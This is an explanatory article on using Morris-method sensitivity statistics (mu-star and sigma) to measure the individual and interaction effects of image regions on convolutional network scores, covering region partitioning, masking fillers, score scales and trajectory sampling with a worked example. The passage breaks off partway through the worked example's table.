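# Mu-star and sigma for image regions: measuring individual and interaction effects in convolutional networks

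## What it means to measure the effect of an image region

Mu-star (μ*) and sigma (σ) are two statistics that describe how strongly one input of a computer model influences its output. An analyst changes the input many times, each time with the other inputs at different settings, and records how far the output moves. Mu-star is the average size of those movements, whatever their direction, and sigma is their spread. Both come from sensitivity analysis, a branch of applied statistics that traces variation in a model's output back to its inputs. Scientists mostly use them on simulations of physical systems such as rivers, drugs and the atmosphere. Researchers have also applied them to convolutional neural networks, which recognise what a picture shows, by treating a patch of the picture as the input. People commonly take mu-star as the patch's importance and sigma as a sign that its effect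 depends on the rest of the image.

### From a picture to a score

A convolutional classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers and outputs one number for each class. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network whose input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The first layer slides 96 small filters across the crop and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Later layers do the same to the output of the layer before, so that units in the second layer respond to corners and edges, and units in the fifth respond to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs. The last layers combine these responses into one output per class, called the logit, and a final function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. To study how the network treats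 one class, a researcher picks one number from this output as the score, such as the logit or the probability of "Pomeranian".

Attribution is the task of dividing a score among the parts of the input. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) starts with a case where this is easy, a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products. An input's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and a reference value, and the contributions sum to the difference between the actual output and the output at the reference. A deep network has no single fixed weight for each input, and a single pixel means little on its own. Analysts therefore often work with regions, which are groups of pixels that change together and count as one input, such as the squares of a grid.

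The most direct way to find out what a region contributes is to cover it and see how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. "Pomeranian" remained the most probable class for most positions of the square, but "tennis ball" replaced it when the face was covered and the ball was visible. In a picture of a car, the output was most sensitive to the wheel.

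These maps are easy to read, and Bau (2024), in the teaching chapter *Salience Maps*, still calls the approach very useful, though he also lists drawbacks. The choice of cover is arbitrary (it could be a shape other than a square, or a blur instead of grey), a full scan takes hundreds of runs of the network, and each map applies to only one image. A more important limitation for mu-star and sigma is that the method always covers a region while leaving the rest of the image intact.

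### Why one covering is not enough

Take a network that gives a score for "face", and suppose that one visible eye is nearly as good as two. With both eyes in view the score is 10. Hide the left eye and it falls to 9.5; hide the right eye instead and it also falls to 9.5. A covering test would give each eye half a point, and a reader of the map would conclude that eyes hardly matter. Hide both, however, and the score falls to 4. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

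What the left eye contributes depends on its context, meaning the state of all the other regions at the moment when the left eye changes. With the right eye visible, the left eye is worth 0.5. With the right eye hidden, it is worth 5.5. The first-order effect of a region is the part of its influence that remains after averaging over all contexts, and if the two contexts here count equally, that is 3 points for each eye. Interaction is the part of the score that no sum of separate contributions can reproduce. The best such sum for the two eyes starts at 5.25 with both hidden and adds 3 for each visible eye, and it misses the true score every time:

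| Left eye | Right eye | Score | Best sum of separate contributions | Left over: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | shown | 10 | 11.25 | −1.25 |
| hidden | shown | 9.5 | 8.25 | +1.25 |
| shown | hidden | 9.5 | 8.25 | +1.25 |
| hidden | hidden | 4 | 5.25 | −1.25 |

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses the same criterion in general form. A set of inputs interacts if the model's function cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of the set. For two eyes, this means the model's function cannot be written as a function of the left eye plus a function of the right eye.

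Redundancy of this kind makes single coverings understate what regions do. With the eyes, the two single losses add up to 1 out of a total of 6. Single coverings overstate what regions do when the regions only count together. Butler and colleagues give the product 3*x*₁*x*₂ as the standard example of an interaction. If each *x* is 1 when a region is visible and 0 when it is hidden, covering either region in the full image lowers the score by 3 points. The two losses add up to 6, although the full image scores only 3.

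Butler and colleagues also warn against confusing interaction with correlation. Interaction is a property of the function that the network computes, not of the photographs. Eyes nearly always appear in pairs in photographs, but if a network responds to each eye separately and adds up the results, the eyes do not interact.

Redundancy like that in the invented network also occurs inside trained ones. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed units from a small network that classifies digits, first singly and then in pairs. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the examples of class 6 when both units were removed, although it had classified those examples correctly when either one was removed alone. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) is closer to the case of the eyes because it concerns input features rather than internal units. It used optimisation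 to construct two features such that removing either one leaves the output unchanged while the other is present. The experimenters expect a good attribution method to credit both features equally. Covering the features one at a time would give them equal credit, but that credit would be zero, which is not very useful. Because the features were constructed, the experiment shows that an image classifier can saturate in this way, but not how often it does so on ordinary photographs.

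The results for real eyes are more mixed. Zeiler and Fergus covered the left eye, the right eye and the nose in five dog photographs, one part at a time, because they wanted to compare the same part across dogs. In *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network*, Arbabzadah, Montavon and colleagues (2016) covered both eyes of a sample face with skin-coloured patches and looked at the happiness score of two networks. Only covering the mouth clearly lowered the score, and covering the eyes sometimes raised it. So which regions can compensate for each other depends on the class, and covering a region can raise or lower a score.

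According to Mehrotra and colleagues, most attribution methods still measure features one by one and miss their joint effects. Some newer methods evaluate sets of regions. *Less is More* (2025), for example, scores whole subsets and builds the most important one by greedy search. Checking every subset is infeasible, because even a seven-by-seven grid has 49 regions and about 563 trillion ways to show some and hide the rest. The alternative is to sample, changing each region in a modest number of contexts and summarising the results.

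### Morris's method and the change to absolute values

The statistician Max Morris published such a scheme for a different purpose in 1991, in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. He was working on computer models of physical systems that have many inputs and are too complicated to analyze mathematically. He wanted to know which inputs matter before anyone spent more computing time. Sensitivity analysts call this preliminary sorting "screening".

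Morris's plan starts from a random setting of all the inputs and changes one input at a time, in random order, so that each run differs from the previous one in a single input. The change in output between two consecutive runs, divided by the size of the step, is an elementary effect. Repeating the procedure from other random settings gives each input several elementary effects, each measured in a different context. Morris summarised these by their mean, mu, and their standard deviation, sigma. A large mean marks an influential input, while a large standard deviation means that the input's effect varies between contexts, either because the output responds non-linearly to that input or because other inputs alter its effect.

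The plan does not assume that only a few inputs matter, that the output moves in one direction as an input grows, or that a simple polynomial approximates the model. Morris considered this an advantage. Any of these assumptions may fail for a trained network, so the method is a natural candidate for analyzing one.

*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) uses the method to screen the eight inputs of a flood model, including the river's flow rate and the height of a dyke, with 45 runs. When the output was the height of the overflow, five inputs mattered, and their sigmas were tiny compared with their mean effects, so each had a nearly constant effect. When the output was the cost in euros, sigma was about as large as the mean effect for four of the inputs. The cost does not change linearly with the water level. A flood costs a million euros however high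 the water rises above the dyke, while in a year without a flood, the maintenance cost is lower the further the water stays below the top. The amount saved by raising the dyke therefore depends on the river's flow rate.

Morris's mu can hide an input's influence because positive and negative effects cancel. If an input raises the output by 3 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its mean effect is zero, the same as for an input that does nothing. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007) demonstrated this in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, using a test function with twelve inputs where the cancellation left most of the means at zero. Sigma is large for such an input, so an analyst who reads both mu and sigma will not overlook it. Reading both is manageable for one output, but Campolongo and colleagues were working with a chemical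 model of a sulphur gas that ocean plankton give off. The model had 56 inputs and five outputs of interest, and reading a separate plot of mu against sigma for every output had become impractical.

They replaced mu with mu-star, the mean of the absolute values of the elementary effects. The input with effects of +3 and −3 now has a mu-star of 3. Mu-star alone was enough to rank the inputs, and the whole analysis took 570 runs of one to five minutes each. Mu-star discards the sign of the effects, but mu keeps it and can be computed from the same effects. If mu and mu-star are both large, the input consistently pushes the output in one direction. If mu is small and mu-star is large, the direction depends on the other inputs. They kept Morris's definition of sigma.

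The method is still used in this form. For example, *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025) uses Morris screening instead of more exact variance-based methods because it needs less computation.

### Regions instead of parameters

A dyke height is one number with a unit, whereas a 32 by 32 pixel square in a colour image is 3,072 numbers, and covering it changes all of them at once. Campolongo and colleagues had already allowed for groups of inputs that change together. Mu-star suits such groups better than mu does, because some inputs may go up while others go down. Painting a region grey, for example, brightens its dark pixels and darkens its bright ones. The absolute change in the score still has a clear meaning, but it doesn't show which pixels in the region were responsible.

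The dyke in the flood model can also have any height between 7 and 9 metres, whereas a region in the simplest set-up is either shown or replaced. There is no natural value to replace it with, as Bau's question about grey and blur illustrates. The analyst must choose one, and a different choice may produce a different effect.

The experimenter also chooses the contexts. Iooss and Lemaître assign each of their inputs a probability distribution (the flow rate, for instance, lies between 500 and 3,000 cubic metres per second), and averages over those distributions describe what the modeller expects of the river. Nothing comparable determines how often a face should appear with one eye greyed out, but the average effects depend on that frequency. In the invented example, the left eye had an average effect of 3 points when the right eye was visible in half of the contexts. If the right eye is visible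 in nine contexts out of ten, the average drops to 1 point, though the network and the photograph are the same. The result also applies only to that photograph and its partly covered versions, whereas Morris's screening covers the whole range of a model's inputs.

Users of the method tend to read mu-star as measuring only what an input does by itself, and sigma as measuring only what it does in combination with other inputs. *Analysis of three dimensional potential problems in non-homogeneous media* (2020) states that mu-star quantifies the individual effect of a parameter and that the variance of the elementary effects indicates the influence of interactions. *Modeling Microglia Activation and Inflammation-Based Neuroprotectant Strategies During Ischemic Stroke* (2020) also uses the variance to estimate a parameter's combined interactions with the others. On this reading, an image region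 with a high mu-star is important, and one with a high sigma has an effect that depends on other regions.

There is reason to doubt that mu-star measures only individual effects and that sigma measures only interactions. *Analysis of three dimensional potential problems in non-homogeneous media* calls mu-star the "total-order sensitivity" a few lines before calling it an individual effect. These are different quantities, because total-order sensitivity combines an input's own effect with every interaction in which it takes part. Campolongo and colleagues proposed mu-star as a substitute for the total that needs less computation. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), a review, follows Morris in treating a large sigma as a sign of non-linear effects as well as interactions, and sigma alone does not separate the two.

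## Choosing the regions, the replacement and the score

Before the first run, the analyst has to decide where to draw the boundaries between regions, what to replace a hidden region with, whether to hide regions fully or by degrees, and which number from the network to use as the score. Different choices can give quite different values of mu-star and sigma for the same network and photograph.

### Where to draw the regions

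The simplest regions are the squares of a fixed grid. A crop of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels, or into 196 squares of 16 by 16. All squares in a grid have the same area, and each keeps its position from one photograph to the next, so their mu-stars are easy to compare. But the grid doesn't follow the outlines of objects, so one square may contain half an eye and a piece of wall.

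Superpixels are irregular regions shaped by the image's content. A common algorithm for drawing them, SLIC, describes each pixel by its position and colour. It assigns every pixel to the nearest of a set of centres, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats until the groups barely change. Pixels in one superpixel often belong to the same object, so Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, consider it reasonable to treat them as one unit.

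Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared the two kinds of region on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using three convolutional networks. They produced importance maps with more than 300 combinations of regions, sampling schemes and formulas. To grade a map, they covered the photograph in ten steps, once starting from the lowest-ranked pixels and once from the highest-ranked. If the map is good, the output for the predicted class stays high in the first case and falls quickly in the second. The grade is the difference between the average outputs in the two cases. With a seven-by-seven grid and one value per region, four of their formulas had average grades between 14.6 and 15.8 percent. With about 49 SLIC superpixels and the same kind of covering, the same formulas had average grades between 17.1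 and 18.0 percent. Changing the regions therefore affected the grades more than changing the formula did.

This is decent evidence that superpixels are better for locating what matters. We can't learn much about sigma from it, because the grade depends only on how a map ranks the pixels.

Superpixel algorithms segment the photograph without using the network, so they can draw boundaries where the network has none. In *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) show this on STL-10, a dataset with ten classes. SLIC cut the open sea around a ship into grid-like pieces. Another common algorithm, Felzenszwalb's, gave a car's door handle its own region. Both isolated parts of a person next to a car, although the dataset has no class for people.

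Their alternative derives the regions from the network by recording the responses of several layers at each position in the image and grouping positions with similar responses. With five groups, the person fell in the same region as the car's wheels for some of the networks, but with more groups she got her own region. Using only the early layers produces regions that follow edges again, because those layers respond to edges. The grouping starts from random centres, so the regions can change from one run to the next. Each network also gets its own regions, which makes it hard to compare mu-stars between networks.

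The partition also determines which interactions sigma can measure. In the invented face network, the left eye's two effects of 0.5 and 5.5 give it a mu-star of 3 and a sigma of 2.5 if both contexts count equally. If a single region covers both eyes instead, hiding it lowers the score from 10 to 4. This effect of 6 is the same in every context, so sigma is zero. The network has not changed, but sigma cannot measure the interaction between the eyes when they are in the same region. It would still measure an interaction between the merged region and another region, such as the mouth.

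Splitting an object has the opposite result, making it look less important and more subject to interactions. Suppose that a network adds 6 points to the score for "car" when a whole wheel is visible and nothing when any part of it is missing. If the wheel is one region, its effect is always 6 and its sigma is zero. If a grid line splits the wheel in two, each half has an effect of 6 when the other half is visible and 0 when it is hidden. With each half visible half of the time, mu-star and sigma are both 3. If the grid cuts the wheel into quarters, each visible half of the time, a quarter has an effect only when the other three are all visible, which happens in one context out of eight. Mu-star falls to 0.75, while sigma is about 2.

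When the regions are too fine, mu-star is spread thinly over an object and sigma is well above mu-star in many squares. When they are too coarse, one region has nearly all of the importance and very little sigma. Merging neighbouring regions and repeating the measurement helps locate an interaction. If sigma disappears, the merged regions interacted only with each other.

Superpixels also differ in area, and hiding a larger one usually removes more of the image's content. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) hid random superpixels from vision transformers, which process an image as a set of separate patches. This changed the predictions more than hiding random 16 by 16 squares did, probably because the superpixels were larger on average. A large superpixel's high mu-star may come only from its size, so its area should be reported alongside its mu-star.

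One advantage of larger units is that they average out noise. Gong and colleagues compared gradient-based maps from separately trained networks, where the gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. The maps were much more alike after averaging over superpixels. Mu-star is computed by hiding regions, not from gradients, so this result applies only by analogy. Gong and colleagues also concede that disagreement between networks matters less to someone debugging one of them.

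### What to put in a region's place

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the analyst has to replace a hidden region with other pixels. The elementary effect then reflects both the removal of the original content and the addition of the replacement, although the analyst wants to measure only the removal.

Some fillers remove too little information. LIME, a widely used attribution method, hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. By default it fills each hidden region, or superpixel, with that region's average colour. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, tried this on a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83 percent probability. When they filled every superpixel but one, the probability was still 77 percent, compared with 9 percent when the filler was black.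 Filling with average colours turns the photograph into a coarse mosaic in which the dog is still recognisable. An analyst who used this filler here would find a small effect for nearly every region and might conclude that the network uses none of the regions.

Sokol and Flach then compared eight ways of colouring the hidden superpixels, on images cut into 5 to 40 pieces. They advise against average colours, which removed the least information. The gap widened as the pieces got smaller, because a small piece is already nearly uniform. Six fixed colours, from white to pink, and a random colour for each piece all gave similar results.

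Solid colours cause a different problem by adding something to the picture. Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for cases where the network bases its output on the filler instead of what remains of the photograph. They blacked out 16 by 16 squares in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the results. With a quarter of each photograph hidden, most predictions already had little to do with the photograph. With half hidden, many predictions fell into a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant squares were blacked out first, which is hard to explain by the loss of content. Replacing black with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave much the same result.

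The same experimenters measured how far the bias distorts importance maps by running LIME on ResNet-50 with eight filler colours and comparing the most important regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The maps agreed little more than random maps would. They also hid the top-ranked regions and counted how often the prediction changed. LIME's map did no better on this test than a random one. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2020), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency mAP Comparison*, likewise found that supposedly neutral fillers affect both the maps and the tests used to grade them.

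These results matter for mu-star and sigma because LIME's random masks are much like the contexts in which an analyst would measure elementary effects. Missingness bias can give a high mu-star to a patch of empty background, because one more black square makes the picture look more like a crossword. It probably raises sigma as well, because the effect of adding a black square depends on how many are already there, and it takes many to form a crossword-like pattern. This interaction is real in the function that the network computes, but it concerns how the network recognises crosswords, not how it recognises dogs.

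Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found direct evidence that the pattern of masked squares matters. Blacking out 16 by 16 squares at random lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 faster than blacking out the most relevant squares first. Relevant squares tend to form a blob, while random ones form a maze. Random on/off masks are also scattered. Jain and colleagues tried squares up to 56 by 56 and found that very large ones reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The bias also significantly affected superpixels.

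An analyst can check for the problem by looking at regions of plain background. If their mu-stars are close to those of the object, the filler is a likely cause. The analyst can also repeat the measurement with a second filler colour, since a ranking that changes with the colour is not very reliable.

Blur avoids the hard edges and odd colours. When Jain and colleagues used it, ResNet-50 showed less missingness bias, but they could still roughly guess the class of a completely blurred photograph by eye. Blur therefore underestimates the importance of regions whose rough shape and colour are enough for the network. Adding a little noise to a region has a similar weakness because, as Balasubramanian and Feizi point out, a network may tolerate slight corruption of a region it relies on heavily. Drawing new noise for every run also adds its own variation to sigma.

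Inpainting fills the gap with a plausible continuation of the surroundings. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visible artefacts when removing pixels. A more powerful generative model makes the picture look more natural, but Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that it may restore a hidden dog's snout. Inpainting also complicates sigma, because the algorithm fills the same region differently depending on what is visible around it. Part of the measured interaction then comes from the inpainting algorithm rather than the classifier.

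Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking, which hides the region inside the network. Before each convolution, the method erases the hidden area and fills a strip along its edge, giving each empty position there the average of its visible neighbours. The strip is only as wide as the filter needs, and it keeps the filters from responding to an artificial edge. The method then passes the mask to the next layer along with the image. A position counts as visible if its filter touched at least one visible position, so the hidden area shrinks from layer to layer. In the network's final averaging step, the method includes only the visible positions.

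They compared the method with black and with grey, the average colour of ImageNet. For each network, they hid more and more 16 by 16 squares in random order and computed the area under the accuracy curve. A network that was always right, however much was hidden, would score 1.

| Network | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.115 | 0.181 | 0.449 |
| DenseNet | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.477 |
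| ResNet-50 | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| ResNet-50, trained with grey patches | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| MobileNet-v3, trained with grey patches | 0.272 | 0.621 | 0.605 |
| EfficientNet, trained with grey patches | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.561 |

Layer masking scores highest by a wide margin on the first three networks. With SLIC superpixels instead of squares, the margin on ResNet-50 is smaller (0.347 for black, 0.418 for grey and 0.542 for layer masking), presumably because superpixels look less like a maze. Averaged over several kinds of region and orders of removal, layer masking scores 0.560 with the strip of neighbouring values and 0.450 with zeros instead, barely better than plain grey at 0.440.

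High accuracy alone does not prove that a replacement is good. Average-colour superpixels would also do well on this test, since they leave so much of the picture intact. Two other experiments strengthen the case for layer masking. In one, Balasubramanian and Feizi hid the whole object with a mask that followed its outline. They then cut the mask into quarters and rearranged them, which kept the covered area the same but destroyed the outline. With the outline intact, a network can still infer from a black patch shaped like sunglasses that the picture contained sunglasses. Layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with the intact outline and the highest with the scrambled one, so the shape of the mask revealed the least about the class.

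The other experiment used LIME on 512 photographs. Hiding the 20 squares that LIME ranked highest reduced accuracy to 70 percent when LIME had used black as the replacement, 61 percent with grey and 33 percent with layer masking. With layer masking, LIME had evidently identified squares that were important to the network's predictions.

The outline experiment also shows a weakness of superpixels. If a superpixel follows the outline of a dark object, blacking it out leaves a silhouette, so the score may change very little. A filler can also exaggerate the change. When the bird was blacked out, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse.

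The lower half of the table shows that the best replacement depends on how the network was trained. Some training recipes paste grey patches over the images, and networks trained that way perform better with grey than with layer masking, so grey is the obvious choice for them. They do not necessarily perform well with black, as EfficientNet's fall from 0.661 to 0.252 shows. For a standard network, layer masking is a good option if the analyst can modify the layers. An analyst who can only send in images and read the outputs has to use a filler and check the results against a second one.

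Changing the network or its outputs can also reduce the bias. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares blacked out, which largely removed the bias, but mu-star and sigma then describe the retrained network and not the original. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear correction to its logits, which reduced the bias in the paper's experiments. The correction may work less well for some kinds of network, and how the bias depends on the architecture and the data is still unknown.

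Vision transformers can avoid the problem by leaving out the hidden patches. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), transformers with patches left out correctly classified images that ResNet-50 misclassified when they were masked. Convolutional networks cannot leave out patches in this way, but layer masking is designed to approximate it.

### Hiding a region fully or by degrees

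In Morris's method, the analyst divides each input's range, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, into a number of levels and moves the input by a fixed step. *Modeling Microglia Activation and Inflammation-Based Neuroprotectant Strategies During Ischemic Stroke* gives the usual formula for the step:

Δ = ℓ / (2(ℓ − 1)),

where ℓ is the number of levels. With two levels, the step is 1. A region is then either hidden or shown, and its elementary effect is the score with the region shown minus the score with it hidden. With four levels, the region can be visible at strengths of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the step is 2/3. It goes from 0 to 2/3 or from 1/3 to 1, and the analyst divides the change in the score by 2/3.

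To show a region at an intermediate strength *m*, the analyst mixes the original pixels with the replacement:

new pixel = *m* × original pixel + (1 − *m*) × replacement pixel.

At *m* = 1/3 with a grey replacement, the region looks like a faint picture behind a grey film. The step should stay large even when there are many levels. *Efficient Methods and Parallel Execution for Algorithm Sensitivity Analysis with Parameter Tuning* (2016), which applies Morris's design to programs that analyze microscope images, notes that the step is typically large because the aim is to cover the whole range of the inputs. A small step would measure only how the network responds to slight fading, which the network may ignore even in a region it needs.

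With on/off masks and a fixed replacement, a region has exactly one effect in each context, so any spread among its effects must come from the other regions. This makes sigma much easier to interpret. Graded masks vary the region's starting strength as well as the context, so a non-linear response to fading, known as curvature, can raise sigma even if the region does not interact with any other. Graded masks are better for questions about strength itself, such as how faint a road sign can become before the network misses it. For questions about which regions depend on each other, on/off masks are simpler and lose nothing essential.

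Fading a region does not remove missingness bias. Jain and colleagues tested a method that searches for the best graded mask on a 14 by 14 grid, with black as the replacement, and its maps for ResNet-50 were no better than random ones. Layer masking uses masks of zeros and ones, so it leaves no fading strength to choose.

A mask can also have soft borders, which differ from graded strength. Pihlgren and Främling replaced the pixels near the centre of a region most strongly and let the replacement fade towards the border. This let them give each pixel its own importance by weighting the values of the nearby regions, which improved the average grade of every formula they tried. Soft borders cause a problem for mu-star and sigma, because neighbouring regions then share pixels and a change to one region also alters part of the next.

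### Logits or probabilities

Even with the regions and the replacement fixed, sigma depends on the scale of the score. For example, two regions, A and B, might each add 4 to a logit that is −2 when both are hidden. The network turns this logit *z* into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

| Region A | Region B | Logit | Probability |
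|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | −2 | 0.119 |
| shown | hidden | 2 | 0.881 |
| hidden | shown | 2 | 0.881 |
| shown | shown | 6 | 0.998 |

In logits, showing A adds 4 whether B is visible or not, so mu-star is 4 and sigma is 0. In probabilities, showing A adds about 0.76 when B is hidden and about 0.12 when B is visible. If the two contexts count equally, mu-star is about 0.44 and sigma is about 0.32. The network adds up the two regions' contributions, and the interaction comes from the sigmoid, which leaves the second region little room to raise a probability that is already 0.88. An analyst who looked only at the probabilities would wrongly report that A and B can stand in for each other, like the two eyes.

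Two regions can also interact in logits but not in probabilities, so whether they interact depends on the scale. Suppose the probability is 0.1 with both regions hidden, 0.3 with either one shown and 0.5 with both shown. Each region adds 0.2 whether the other is hidden or shown, so sigma is 0 in probabilities. The corresponding logits are about −2.20, −0.85 and 0. Each region then adds 1.35 when the other is hidden and 0.85 when it is shown, so sigma is 0.25.

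In a network with many classes, softmax makes the probability of each class depend on the logits of all of them, so hiding a region can change a class's probability without changing the evidence for that class. Suppose a network has only two classes, "Pomeranian" and "tennis ball", and gives them logits of 5 and 3 for a photograph. The probability of "Pomeranian" is then 0.88. Hiding the ball lowers the second logit to −1 and raises that probability to 0.998, although the logit for "Pomeranian" is still 5.

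A region can have a high mu-star for a logit but no influence on the decision if it shifts every logit by the same amount, because such a shift leaves all the probabilities unchanged. To explain why the network ranks one class above another, the difference between their logits is a better score. Equal shifts cancel, and the difference doesn't flatten out as a probability does.

Researchers have used both scales. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, LIME predicts the logit of the original class, while Gong and colleagues take gradients of the softmax output. The logit, or a difference of logits, is suited to studying how a network combines evidence from different regions. The probability is the right score if something downstream depends on it, such as an alarm that goes off at 0.9, because the flattening is then part of the behaviour under study.

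The scale may be badly chosen if the intact image has a probability close to 1 and many of the regions have tiny effects in most contexts but very large ones in a few. To check this, the analyst can save all the logits from every run and compute mu-star and sigma on either scale without running the network again. If sigma is large in probabilities and close to zero in logits, the regions do not interact before the final function. If showing a region raises the score in one context and lowers it in another, no change of scale that preserves the order of the scores can make the two effects equal, so the interaction remains.

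## Sampling contexts and computing the two numbers

Once the analyst has fixed the regions, the replacement and the score, every on/off mask gives one image and therefore one score. The analyst then chooses which masks to run and computes mu-star and sigma from their scores.

### The formulas

The elementary effect of a region in one context is

EE = (score with the region shown − score with the region hidden) / Δ,

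with every other region in the same state in both runs. For on/off masks Δ is 1. Given *r* effects of the same region, EE₁ to EEᵣ, each from its own random context, the measures are

mu = (EE₁ + EE₂ + … + EEᵣ) / *r*

mu-star = (|EE₁| + |EE₂| + … + |EEᵣ|) / *r*

sigma = √( [(EE₁ − mu)² + (EE₂ − mu)² + … + (EEᵣ − mu)²] / *r* ).

Sigma measures distances from mu, not from mu-star, so a region with effects of +3 and −3 has a sigma of 3.

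Published formulas for sigma differ in their divisor. Iooss and Lemaître divide by *r*, as do *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (2024) and two software manuals, mogp-emulator's *Procedure* and UQpy's *Morris Screening*. *Analysis of three dimensional potential problems in non-homogeneous media* and the Python library SALib divide by *r* − 1, because a sample of effects lies closer to its own mean than to the mean over all contexts. The smaller divisor raises sigma by 15 percent when *r* is 4, 5 percent when it is 10 and less than 3 percent when it is 20. The increase is proportionally the same for every region, so the order of the sigmas doesn't change, but the divisor matters when comparing sigmas between studies with few effects per region.

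Mu-star is always at least the absolute value of mu and at most √(mu² + sigma²). A result outside these limits means the code has a mistake.

### Building the trajectories

Measuring each effect on its own takes two runs, one with the region shown and one with it hidden. Morris's trajectories need fewer runs per effect because most runs serve two effects, as the end of one step and the start of the next. The procedure for on/off masks follows.

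1. Toss a fair coin for each region to decide whether it starts shown or hidden. Run the network on this mask and record the score.
2. Put the regions in a random order.
3. Change the first region in that order, hiding it if it is visible and showing it if it is hidden. Run the network again and record the new score.
4. Subtract the score with the region hidden from the score with the region shown, and save the result as one effect of that region.
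5. Leave the region in its new state and move on to the next one, until every region has changed once.
6. Repeat from step 1 with a new starting mask and a new order, until there are *r* trajectories.
7. Compute mu, mu-star and sigma for each region from its *r* effects.

An easy mistake in step 4 is to always subtract the earlier score from the later one, which reverses the sign of the effect whenever a step hides a region. This changes mu and sigma but not mu-star, which uses absolute values. A region that always adds 2 points would seem to have effects of +2 and −2, and its sigma would be about 2 instead of 0.

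The coin tosses make every context equally likely, whatever the order of the regions. With 49 regions, each region has 2⁴⁸ possible contexts, or about 281 trillion, and 20 trajectories sample 20 of them. On average half of the other 48 regions are visible, and the number visible lies between 17 and 31 in about 97 percent of contexts, so the sampled images are almost never close to the intact photograph. Jain and colleagues found strong missingness bias at this level of masking, so a poor replacement does the most harm in the contexts that the trajectories sample.

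Each region changes once in a trajectory, so the final mask is always the opposite of the starting one. A trajectory that starts with 80 percent of the regions visible therefore ends with 20 percent visible. To study nearly intact images, an analyst has to draw a separate context for each effect instead of using trajectories, for example by making each of the other regions visible with a probability of 0.8. This takes two runs per effect. The results then describe those contexts, and they may differ a lot from results with half of the image hidden.

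Campolongo and colleagues proposed a different refinement that spreads the trajectories out. Their procedure generates 500 to 1,000 random trajectories and keeps a few, such as 10, that lie as far apart as possible. The distance between two trajectories is the sum of the straight-line distances between each point of one and each point of the other. In a test with four inputs, four levels and 20 trajectories, the selected sample covered the levels more evenly than a purely random one. Trying every set of 10 out of 500 would take about 2.5 × 10²⁰ comparisons, and they left finding a better algorithm to later research.

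The refinement probably helps little for image masks. The straight-line distance between two on/off masks is the square root of the number of regions in which they differ, and two random masks of 49 regions nearly always differ in roughly half of them, so these distances vary little. Campolongo and colleagues also found that the refinement's advantage disappears in large samples, and a network is usually fast enough to allow a large sample. With random trajectories, the analyst can also add more later without discarding the old ones.

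### A worked example with four regions

Suppose that a network computes the score

score = 2*z*₁ + 3*z*₂*z*₃,

where each *z* is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Region 1 adds 2 points by itself. Regions 2 and 3 add 3 points together and nothing separately, and region 4 has no influence. The table lists four trajectories, A to D. In each mask, the four digits give the states of regions 1 to 4.

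| Trajectory | Step | Mask | Score | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | start | 0000 | 0 | |
| A | show region 2 | 0100 | 0 | region 2: 0 − 0 = 0 |
| A | show region 3 | 0110 | 3 | region 3: 3 − 0 = 3 |
| A | show region 1 | 1110 | 5 | region 1: 5 − 3 = 2 |
| A | show region 4 | 1111 | 5 | region 4: 5 − 5 = 0 |
| B | start | 1011 | 2 | |
| B | hide region 3 | 1001 | 2 | region 3: 2 − 2 = 0 |
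| B | show region 2 | 1101 | 2 | region 2: 2 − 2 = 0 |
| B | hide region 4 | 1100 | 2 | region 4: 2 − 2 = 0 |
| B | hide region 1 | 0100 | 0 | region 1: 2 − 0 = 2 |
| C | start | 0110 | 3 | |
| C | hide region 2 | 0010 | 0 | region 2: 3 − 0 = 3 |
| C | show region 1 | 1010 | 2 | region 1: 2 − 0 = 2 |
| C | hide region 3 | 1000 | 2 | region 3: 2 − 2 = 0 |
| C | show region 4 | 1001 | 2 | region 4: 2 − 2 = 0 |
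| D | start | 1100 | 2 | |
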